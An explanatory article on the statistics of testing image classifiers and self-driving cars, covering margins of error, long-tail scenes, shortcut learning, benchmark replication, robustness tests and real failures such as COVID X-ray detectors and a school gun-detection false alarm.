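ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, so an error rate of 20% on it has a margin of error of 0.35 percentage points either way. This margin does not depend on how many possible images there are, unless the test set included a large share of them, in which case the margin would be narrower.

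Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, makes the same point to people who doubt that its mileage can be compared with the billions of miles people drive. Suppose 10 of the 20 pupils in a class fail an exam that 30% of pupils fail elsewhere. The class is too small to show that its failure rate differs from the average, and it makes almost no difference whether the 30% comes from 1,000 pupils in a district or 100,000 in a state. If only one of the 20 failed, the class would differ significantly from both.

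A classifier that makes no mistakes on the test needs a different calculation, because the formula would give it a margin of zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A perfect score on 50,000 images puts the failure rate below about one in 17,000. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, a classifier must label 3 billion images without a mistake. At ten images a second, that takes nine and a half years, and a single mistake raises the requirement to 4.7 billion images.

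The test images also need correct labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's test set are wrong. At that rate, 3 billion labels would include 180 million errors, which would hide the three or so classifier mistakes that the test is meant to find.

These formulas also require independent images. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 50,000 frames in 28 minutes, but most of them show nearly the same scene as the frame before. Classifying all of them correctly is therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy than classifying 50,000 independent images correctly.

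### How far a car must drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used this arithmetic to work out how many miles of test driving would show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

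The cars will presumably not be perfect, and measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. If they caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before that many occurred. Less serious events are more frequent, so measuring their rates takes far fewer miles.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
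|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5% safer, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that, before release, developers cannot show by test driving alone that their cars cause fewer deaths and injuries.

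Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, which is about the distance in the first row. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would average about 2.9 deaths over that distance, with a 5.3% chance of none. So even a record of no deaths would just miss the usual 5% threshold. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone.

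The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because they are more common and the difference is large. In 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo counted 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. An outside comparison also favoured Waymo, though by less. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones and found a crash rate 68% lower. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but there were too few driverless miles there for a reliable comparison, even with the enormous number of human miles.

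These records describe the performance of a whole car, with several kinds of sensor and remote staff who can help in difficult situations, so they don't show how reliable an image classifier is by itself. The miles also came from paid service, whereas RAND asked about testing before release. They combine several versions of the software, but the rule of three strictly applies to one fixed system, so a change that affects how the car recognises things should restart the count.

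### A million rare scenes

A precise error rate gives very little information about which images cause the errors. The many kinds of scene that are each rare but together common are usually called the *long tail*. Suppose there are a million such kinds, each with a probability of $10^{-7}$, so that together they make up a tenth of all images. If a classifier handles every common scene correctly but fails on 10,000 of the rare kinds, its error rate is $10{,}000 \times 10^{-7}$, or 0.1%.

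A test on 50,000 random images would show about 50 errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate fairly well, with a 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.13%. But almost every error would be of a different kind, so the test would reveal only about 50 of the 10,000 failing kinds, or 0.5%. If the developers then corrected those 50 kinds without breaking anything else, the error rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.0995%.

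| Random test images | Expected errors | Failing kinds found | Error rate after correcting those kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | 50 (0.5%) | 0.0995% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 952 (9.5%) | 0.090% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 6,321 (63%) | 0.037% |
| 30 million | 30,000 | 9,502 (95%) | 0.005% |

If this classifier processed 10 million images a day, it would fail on about 10,000 of them. By the end of the first day, its users would have encountered 63% of the kinds of scene it fails on, over a hundred times as many as the test had found. The developers could have predicted the number of failures almost exactly from the test score, but nearly every failure would involve a kind of scene on which they had not seen the classifier fail.

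The table assumes equal probabilities, which makes it too optimistic about large tests. In a real long tail, some kinds are a thousand times rarer than others, and a test big enough to find most of the common kinds would include almost none of the rare ones. The error rate also counts every mistake equally. Yuille and Liu point out that training data for self-driving cars almost never include babies sitting in the road, so failing to detect one would hardly change a car's average score.

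### Estimating what the test has missed

The developers in this example can find out that most of the failing kinds are still missing, even though they can't list them. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. Let $N_1$ be the number of kinds that appear exactly once among $n$ images. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next image belongs to a kind not yet seen is

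$$\hat M = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

We can see why by removing one image at random from the sample and treating it as the next one to arrive. Its kind is missing from the remaining images only if that kind appeared exactly once in the sample, and the chance of picking such an image is $N_1/n$.

In the test of 50,000 images, about 4,975 of the rare kinds would appear exactly once. Dividing by 50,000 gives an estimate of 9.95%, which matches the true probability of meeting an unseen rare kind. Developers can apply the same calculation to the errors alone, since whether errors repeat can matter as much as how many there are. If all 50 errors are of different kinds, unseen kinds of failure account for an estimated 50/50,000, or 0.1% of images, which is the whole error rate. If the 50 errors were instead of five kinds, with ten errors each, the estimate would be zero, and correcting those five kinds would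 remove most of the problem.

To apply this to photographs, someone must decide when two errors are the same kind. If "sofa with an animal pattern" counts as one kind, a second leopard-print sofa is a repeat. If every photograph counts as its own kind, $N_1$ equals $n$ and the next image is always new. The estimate also gives only the total probability of the unseen kinds, not how many there are or how much harm they would do.

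### Why a shortcut passes the test

So far the test images and the images in use have come from the same source, a condition that a shortcut depends on. Suppose that one in 1,000 photographs of cows shows the animal on a beach, and that a classifier labels cows purely by the grass. ImageNet's test set has 50 pictures in each category. There is a 95% chance that none of the 50 cow pictures shows a beach, and the classifier would then get them all right.

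A bigger test would measure the failure rate more precisely, but the rate would still be 0.1% of cows. If a farm by the sea bought the classifier and half of its photographs showed cows on the beach, the failure rate would be about 50%. Both figures are correct, because the error rate of a classifier that relies on a shortcut equals the share of pictures in which the shortcut gives the wrong label. That share can change greatly even if the classifier stays the same.

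Random sampling works once a tester knows which kind of scene to test. If a classifier correctly labels 3,000 random photographs of cows on beaches, then by the rule of three its failure rate on such scenes is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If one in 1,000 cow photographs is taken on a beach, finding those 3,000 by chance would take about 3 million random photographs of cows, but a tester who thought of beaches could go and take them.

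The driving records also depend on where they were collected. Waymo says its cities get no appreciable snow, so neither its miles nor the human miles used for comparison provide information about driving in snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts make a similar point about the roads, since the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. More miles in the same cities would narrow the margins of error but would still leave out snow and other roads.

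#### Equal scores, different classifiers

Classifiers that score almost the same on a test set can differ much more on other kinds of pictures. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet in the same way, except for the random numbers that set their starting weights and the order of the pictures. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and more than 2 points on pictures made blocky by reducing their resolution.

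D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but behave differently on other data. The stars and moons experiment is an extreme case, but they also found underspecification in networks of practical size. For example, networks that classify photographs of the retina had similar scores on images from familiar types of camera, but their scores differed on a type missing from the training data.

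A developer who trained one such network and saw a good score would not know whether it was among the better or the worse ones under a different camera. Training several networks would reveal that they differ only if the developer thought to test them on other cameras. The experiment is weaker evidence about large shortcuts, because networks trained on the same pictures might all rely on the same background and fail together, with no spread in their scores.

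### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

Researchers have compared classifiers on the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures for years and kept the designs that did well. This could make the scores too high, because the margins above assume that nobody chose the classifier by its results on the test. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

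Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The margin of error on 10,000 pictures is about 1 point, so chance cannot explain the drop. Repeated use of the old test cannot easily explain it either. If researchers had fitted their designs to the old pictures, the newest networks should have lost the most. Instead, the networks kept nearly the same ranking, and those with higher scores on the old test tended to lose slightly less.

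The explanation seems to lie in how people selected the pictures. For both test sets, paid workers marked which candidate pictures showed a given category. Recht and colleagues call the share of workers who marked a picture its *selection frequency*, and they made three versions of the new test with different selection frequencies. The average in the original test was 0.71.

| Version of the new test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
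|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Pictures with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The classifiers were the same in every row. Choosing the pictures more or less strictly changed their accuracy by about 14 points, although each version consists of ordinary photographs in the same 1,000 categories.

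The drop in the first row is still puzzling, since those pictures were supposed to match the original ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of it to noise in the selection frequencies. With only about ten workers per picture, some pictures get a high frequency by luck. A high frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a new picture than for an original one, because the new candidates were on average less clear examples of their categories. The matched pictures were therefore harder than their frequencies suggested. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues attribute only about 3.6 points (± 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop to other causes.

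So the rebuilt test is poor evidence that classifiers collapse on new photographs, though people have often cited it that way. It shows that a score from a same-distribution test applies only to pictures collected the same way, and that a difference in collection too subtle for careful researchers to notice can change the score by several times its statistical margin of error. The stable ranking supports using such tests to decide which of two designs is better. It doesn't conflict with the results on underspecification, which concern networks with the same score.

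### Choosing test images instead of drawing them at random

A randomly sampled test set consists mostly of common scenes. In the long-tail example, nine tenths of the 50,000 images showed scenes that the classifier always got right. If a tester could list the million rare kinds and test one image from each of 50,000 of them, the test would find about 500 failing kinds instead of 50. Yuille and Liu recommend focusing on the worst cases rather than the average, and compare this to how engineers look for the weak points of an aeroplane. Researchers have tried several ways of testing the worst cases, each with a different guarantee.

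#### Every pair of conditions

Software testers often can't try every combination of a program's settings, so they make sure that every pair of values occurs in at least one test. This takes few tests because each one covers many pairs. For Yuille and Liu's 13 settings, trying the pairs one at a time would take 78 million pictures, but a well-planned set of about 1.02 million includes every pair. With ten values per setting, 169 pictures are enough for all pairs and 2,197 for all triples.

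A test that includes every pair (or triple) of values will trigger any failure that one pair (or triple) causes by itself. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported in 2004 that one or two conditions had triggered most of the software failures they examined, and that none had needed more than six. Nobody has shown anything like this for image classifiers, which add up thousands of small pieces of evidence. A failure may require a particular animal, pose, background and light together, and the test could include every pair of these without combining all four.

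The tester also has to list the settings and their values. If the listed upholstery values are leather, linen and velvet, the test set can cover every pair of listed values without including a leopard-print sofa.

#### Every neuron

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoids the need for a list by looking inside the network. Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run, and DeepXplore does something similar with neurons, the small units whose outputs make up each layer. A neuron counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold, and

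$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons that at least one test image activates}}{\text{all neurons}}$$

Pei and colleagues start with several networks trained for the same task and an image on which the networks agree. They then alter the image step by step to make one network change its answer and to activate an inactive neuron. Disagreement indicates that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. They found thousands of errors this way, in networks that included ImageNet classifiers and networks for steering a car.

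Full neuron coverage, meaning that every neuron is activated by at least one test image, guarantees very little. Two images could together activate every neuron, while a network with 1,000 neurons has $2^{1000}$ possible patterns of active and inactive ones. An active neuron also isn't equivalent to an executed line of code, because a network runs all of its calculations on every image. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated some test images to raise coverage and others without that aim. Test sets with higher coverage tended to reveal fewer defects and contain images that looked less natural.

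Comparing networks is the more useful half of the method, but it misses any error that the networks share. If every network labels the bird feeder "hummingbird", there is no disagreement to detect. This gap is serious because Geirhos's networks agreed with each other much more than with people.

#### Every image within a small distance

Formal verification replaces trials with a proof. For a given image, it shows that every other image within some distance gets the same label, including images that nobody has generated. Proofs for large networks are hard to compute, so researchers often use *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. They add random noise of size $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and use the label that the network gives most often. If that label wins on a share $p_A$ of all noisy copies, with $p_A$ above one half, no change smaller than

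$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a label that wins 84% of the time, $R$ is 0.5. The computer estimates $p_A$ by sampling, which works very well in this case, because the noise comes from a known distribution and the copies are independent.

With $R = 0.5$, the method of Cohen and colleagues gave correct and guaranteed labels for 49% of ImageNet test pictures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022. A distance of 0.5 is small. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by a third of one brightness level out of 256. Darkening 1% of the picture by a tenth of the brightness range is a change of 3.9, nearly eight times the guaranteed distance.

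Verification therefore addresses adversarial perturbations but not unfamiliar scenes, because moving a cow from a field to a beach takes the image far outside any such region. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is right, so a network could be verified to label the leopard-print sofa a jaguar under every change to the pixels within $R$.

#### Searching for failures

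In the lecture slides *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, Yuille suggests replacing the fixed test set with "adversarial examiners", which change the test to probe a classifier's weaknesses. If a network is unsure about sofas seen from above, for example, an examiner might test it on more of them. The slides give no results, but others have searched for classifiers' weaknesses in similar ways.

Searching for failures is easiest when researchers already know what makes a task hard. Yuille and Liu describe work on judging depth from two cameras, which is difficult for shiny or textureless surfaces. Researchers can use a graphics program to make a surface gradually shinier until a method fails, which gives the method's limit for that one condition. Yuille and Liu add that most visual tasks have no such short list of hazards. They suggest a broader search in which the program hides part of an object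 or changes its material, as long as a person would still recognise it.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2019) rotated 3D computer models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, to all angles. Image classifiers that recognised the objects in their usual positions mislabelled them in 97% of the possible poses. The error rate on the road would be lower, because most of those poses have the bus tipped over or on its roof. But buses do overturn in accidents, and a random test set would need a very large number of pictures to include an overturned one.

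Image generators let testers search for a classifier's errors by description. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) combined words for attributes such as an object's type, colour and surroundings into descriptions, and had a generator produce images of each. They chose which combinations to try using combinatorial testing, a method from software testing. In a controlled test, where they knew which descriptions caused errors, the search identified them accurately. It then found new systematic errors in ImageNet classifiers. A flaw in a generated image can also cause a classifier to fail, so testers need to confirm such failures with real photographs.

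A search that finds a failure proves that the failure exists. A search that finds none proves much less, because it may have looked in the wrong places. The failures it does find also come without frequencies. In principle a tester can restore them by weighting each result:

$$\text{error rate} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\text{fail}(x_i)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability that the search tries image $x$, $p(x)$ is its probability in use, and $\text{fail}(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The formula works only if the search has some chance of trying every image that occurs in use. It also requires $p(x)$ for each photograph, which nobody knows. A developer can estimate the frequency of a broad condition, such as snow, from weather records, but no such records exist for leopard-print sofas.

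## Failures that test scores did not predict

A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training pictures contains the same shortcuts and the same kinds of labelling mistakes, and it leaves out most rare scenes. Each of these can hide a failure that later surprises a classifier's builders. The failures look similar, because in each case the classifier gives an apparently absurd label to a picture that people find easy, so telling the causes apart usually takes an experiment.

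| Cause | Example | Why the test score missed it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut stops holding | A bird feeder without a hummingbird | The shortcut gives right answers on the test pictures | Change only the suspected signal and see whether the label changes |
| The training pictures never included such a scene | A bus lying on its side | The test pictures don't include it either | Move the object back towards an ordinary view |
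| The label is ambiguous or wrong | A bee on a honeycomb, labelled only "honeycomb" | The test counts a reasonable answer as a mistake, or a mistake as correct | Ask several people which labels fit |

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

The rotated-object experiment in *Strike (with) a Pose* comes closest to isolating the effect of unfamiliar scenes. Alcorn and colleagues took 30 realistic computer models of things found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, and first drew each from 36 ordinary viewpoints. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled 83% of these pictures correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's photographs, so their artificial look did not stop it from recognising the objects. All the pictures had the same plain background, which rules out misleading scenery as a cause of errors.

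The researchers then placed the 30 objects at random angles and positions in front of the camera. The 97% failure rate is the median across the objects in this test. Changing the lighting made little difference. The network did far better on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side. Tilting an object by about 8 degrees was sometimes enough to change a correct label to a wrong one.

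This rate doesn't measure how the network compares with people. Most of the correct answers came from objects close to the camera, so some of the failures probably show objects too small for a person to name easily. Alcorn and colleagues claim only that people can recognise many of the mislabelled pictures. They also found that the network mislabelled some real photographs of objects in similar poses.

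"Strike (with) a Pose" reports that 99.4% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled ResNet-50. This is weak evidence of a shared weakness if ResNet-50 fails on about 97% of all poses, because it would then fail on about 97% of Inception-v3's failures by chance. The result for YOLOv3 is more informative. This network, which finds and labels objects and was trained on a different collection of images, failed on 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3.

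### Photographs that nobody altered

Computer graphics let a researcher change one thing at a time, but a classifier may fail because the images are rendered, not because of the change. ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests similar changes with real photographs. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its makers crowdsourced the pictures and controlled the backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Barbu and colleagues reported that classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on earlier tests. Because the background and the view both change, the drop doesn't show how much of it comes from shortcuts and how much from unfamiliar views.

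In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unedited photographs that image classifiers mislabel. They downloaded photographs that users of websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had tagged with the name of an ImageNet category. Two ResNet-50 networks then labelled ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label a score above 15%. They also limited how often the same mistake could appear, then chose clear photographs by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories.

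For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs. The networks failed on 8,925 of them, or 11%, so failures were common. The limit on repeated confusions reduced these failures to 1,452, and the researchers kept 80. Some of the 8,925 photographs may have had a wrong tag or an insect too small to see, but the rule about ten crops made it hard for a photograph to count as a failure.

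A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of ImageNet-A right. That score means little by itself, because the researchers selected the photographs to defeat networks of this kind. But networks with other designs, which were not used to select the photographs, also did badly. VGG-19 scored 2.1%, DenseNet-121 scored 2.2%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of ImageNet's own pictures in the same 200 categories right, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right.

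After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers describe several patterns in the mistakes. The networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails, which look like shortcuts. But a network that labels every snowy picture "shovel" may be using the snow or something else that often appears with it. To find out, researchers need to change the suspected signal and see whether the label changes, as they did in one example. A network labelled a picture "banana" with high confidence, then gave the correct label when they changed the picture's colours.

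Ambiguous labels probably explain few of the errors on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues left out overlapping categories such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and had graduate students memorise the list of categories so that they could reject pictures that fitted more than one. Ambiguous labels are more common in ImageNet's own test set. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model scores 88.4% there with the original labels and 90.4% with ReaL, an alternative set of labels. About a sixth of the model's apparent mistakes therefore disappear when the labels change.

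### Do misleading textures explain these photographs?

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) claim that texture bias explains natural adversarial examples, because over 90% of these images contain a texture that doesn't fit their true label. Their method makes this number much less informative than it seems.

They first gave a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet 362,880 artificial pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped" and "fluffy", and recorded its answers. For each texture $i$, this produced a list $t_i$ of how strongly the network associates the texture with each of the 1,000 labels. Grids, for example, go with window screens. To decide which texture a photograph $x$ contains, they compared these lists with $p(x)$, the network's scores for that photograph:

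$$\text{texture}(x) = \arg\max_i \frac{p(x)\cdot t_i}{\lVert p(x)\rVert\,\lVert t_i\rVert}$$

The photograph affects the result only through the network's scores. If the network calls a dragonfly a window screen, the formula will tend to assign a grid texture to the photograph whether or not it contains a grid. That texture will usually differ from the most common one for the true label, so the mistake itself makes a mismatch likely, and the mismatch isn't independent evidence of what caused the mistake. With 56 equally common textures, choosing one at random would produce a mismatch about 98% of the time.

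Hoak and colleagues checked the method against human judgement. Ten graduate students chose the best of four textures for photographs from ImageNet's test set. Their choices matched the formula's 61% of the time; guessing would have matched 25% of the time. The match was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but 13% for "cobwebbed". The check shows that the formula picks up some visible texture in ordinary pictures. It didn't include photographs from ImageNet-A, where the formula is most likely to go wrong because the networks mislabel them.

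The results on isolated textures are more convincing. The ResNet-50 labeled over 25,000 of the artificial pictures, about 7%, with more than 96% confidence. Texture alone can therefore produce a confident label, which makes it a plausible cause of some failures on natural images, but the study doesn't establish how many.

### What newer models score

The 2% scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Perception Encoder* (2025) compares models trained to match pictures with captions. These models classify a picture by assigning it the label whose text matches it best, without further training on ImageNet's labels.

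| Model | Parameters in the image part | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP B/16 | 0.1 billion | 76.2% | 70.7% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 0.1 billion | 78.2% | 73.6% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder B | 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 g-opt | 1.1 billion | 85.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 92.6% |

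The largest models match or slightly exceed the estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A. DINOv3, with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, scores 86.9% on ImageNet-A and 79.0% on ObjectNet.

The columns cover different sets of categories. ImageNet has 1,000, including breeds of terrier that most people couldn't tell apart, while ImageNet-A has 200, so a higher score on ImageNet-A doesn't show that it has become easier than ImageNet. The ObjectNet column covers only the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. On all 313 ObjectNet categories, the largest Perception Encoder scores 79.0% instead of 88.2%.

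Ordinary ImageNet accuracy still predicts the other scores poorly. SigLIP 2 B/16 and Perception Encoder B score almost the same on ImageNet, but Perception Encoder B scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-A and nearly 2 points lower on ObjectNet. Perception Encoder L scores 5 points higher than Perception Encoder B on ImageNet, but almost 27 points higher on ImageNet-A.

ImageNet-A also records how networks failed in 2019. Perception Encoder G misclassifies about 555 of the dataset's 7,500 photographs, but the model's own characteristic failures may be on other kinds of images. Finding them would require running the same filter against the new model, which would score low on the resulting photographs by design.

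General-purpose AI models that accept images also do worse on unfamiliar material. In *AdaLoop* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of visual puzzles from a familiar distribution and 80.6% of those from a different one. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 71.3% to 48.7%. The puzzles include counting points and completing jigsaws, so these drops don't measure how well the models name objects.

### X-rays from another hospital

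Medical classifiers provide a clearer example of a shortcut that stops working. Early in the pandemic, researchers often trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from new collections and X-rays of other people from older ones. The collections came from different hospitals, so the source of an X-ray predicted the diagnosis.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined detectors of COVID-19 in chest X-rays in a 2021 paper. The detectors were almost perfect on held-back X-rays from the collections used in training, but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The parts of the image that affected their answers included the edges and the markers that radiographers place beside the patient to show left and right, neither of which is a sign of disease.

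A network's accuracy can drop at a new hospital because the patients there are older or less severely ill, so a drop alone doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. In this case, the markers make the shortcut explanation much stronger. Measuring how much the shortcut mattered still required external data, because the original collections all contained it.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. This could happen if, for example, staff examined badly injured patients on a different machine. The scanner type would then help predict fractures until the hospital changed its routine or replaced the machine.

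### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

In October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of Doritos as a possible firearm. The system, made by Omnilert, analyses video from the school district's existing security cameras. The student, Taki Allen, was waiting for a lift home after football practice.

Tsui and Sottile report in CNN's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that the district's security department reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal didn't immediately realise this and reported the matter to the school's resource officer, who called the local police. Armed officers handcuffed and searched Allen, who said that they had pointed a gun at him and that he wondered whether he was about to die. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished the crisps and put the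 bag in his pocket minutes before the police arrived.

The software made the first mistake, but the human review corrected it. The police came because news of the correction didn't reach the principal in time. Omnilert expressed regret and said the process had "functioned as intended" by passing a possible threat to a person for checking. That fairly describes the company's part, but not the whole process, which ended with a student in handcuffs.

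Nobody has publicly established why the software flagged the bag. Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School* quotes an Omnilert spokesperson who blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. Allen said he held it with two hands and one finger out. The software may have relied on a shortcut, or its training pictures may have included too few people holding snacks. Its makers may also have set it to raise an alarm on weak evidence, because missing a real gun is worse than asking a person to look at a picture. Finding the cause would require testing the software with the same camera and light while varying the bag and the grip separately.

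False alarms are almost certain at this scale. The district has over 7,000 cameras. If the software checked one frame a second from each camera for ten hours a day, it would check more than 252 million frames daily. Even one false alarm per 100 million frames would mean two or three a day. The makers built in human review because they could expect false alarms, but they could not predict that a bag of Doritos would cause one.

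Education Week (2026) discusses the incident alongside other failures of school security, including a student in Dallas who walked through metal detectors in April 2024 and later shot a classmate. The school police blamed human error for the Dallas failure. Crashes can also be hard to explain from the outside. Alcorn and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. They say only that this view might have been unlike the training data.

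### Why people are surprised

People tend to judge how hard a picture is by how hard they find it themselves. This predicts another person's mistakes reasonably well but a network's much less well, as the low error consistency between people and networks showed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a classifier whose answer changed erratically between frames of a swimming alligator. For other images of the animal, its answer was "cliff", "lynx" or "fox squirrel". A person who sees the same alligator every time has no reason to expect any of these labels.

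People may also imagine objects as too tidy when they think about a task. Anh Nguyen, who worked on the pose experiment, told Gizmodo that a home robot looking for someone's keys will find things lying in any position. The robot's developers know this too, but photographs of keys are more likely to show them neatly in view.

A classifier's confidence gives some warning of its errors, but not enough. In the pose experiment, the network's typical confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong, so a developer could avoid many errors by sending uncertain cases to a person. But the network also gave 797 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7, and it made such mistakes at every angle and distance. Gizmodo reports that a classifier labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although there was no pumpkin in the picture. This can happen because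 the scores only measure how well each label fits compared with the others on the list, so a label that fits badly can still score high if the others fit much worse.

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected ImageNet-O, 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They chose photographs that a ResNet-50 confidently mislabeled, so that network was bound to do badly. AlexNet and VGG-16 were not used to select them, but their confidence was also no better than chance at separating these photographs from ordinary ones.

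### Whether the failures were unexpected

Some of these failures were foreseeable. Anyone who knew that the infected and uninfected patients came from different hospitals could have predicted that a COVID-19 detector might learn to recognise the hospital. Someone who noticed that hummingbirds are often photographed at feeders could have predicted that a classifier might label an empty feeder as a hummingbird. Particular mistakes, such as labelling an alligator as a fox squirrel, are much harder to predict, so the argument that failures will surprise people is stronger for individual pictures than for broad kinds of failure.

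Developers might hope to discover shortcuts in advance with *explanation tools*, which try to show why a finished network gave an answer. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these tools work when the user doesn't already know what to look for. They deliberately added a signal to the training pictures of one category, such as a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background. They measured how much a network relied on the signal by adding it to pictures from other categories:

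$$\text{reliance} = P(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the signal} \mid \text{answer is not } j \text{ without it})$$

Here $j$ is the category that had the signal in training. A network that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut, and one that scored below 0.1 for every signal counted as sound.

Several of the tools produce a *heat map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. On an X-ray with a tag, the maps usually highlighted the tag if the network relied on it, but they often did so for a sound network as well. All of these tools did poorly with the blurred background, which is hard to see even for someone who suspects it. On X-rays without the tag, most of the maps differed between the two networks, but an engineer with only one network has no second set of maps for comparison.

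Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
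|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty network than predictions alone did, but no group clearly rejected it. The only group that rejected it had both a warning and a tool that ranks concepts, such as "stripes", by importance, though the tool covers only concepts that someone has thought to name.

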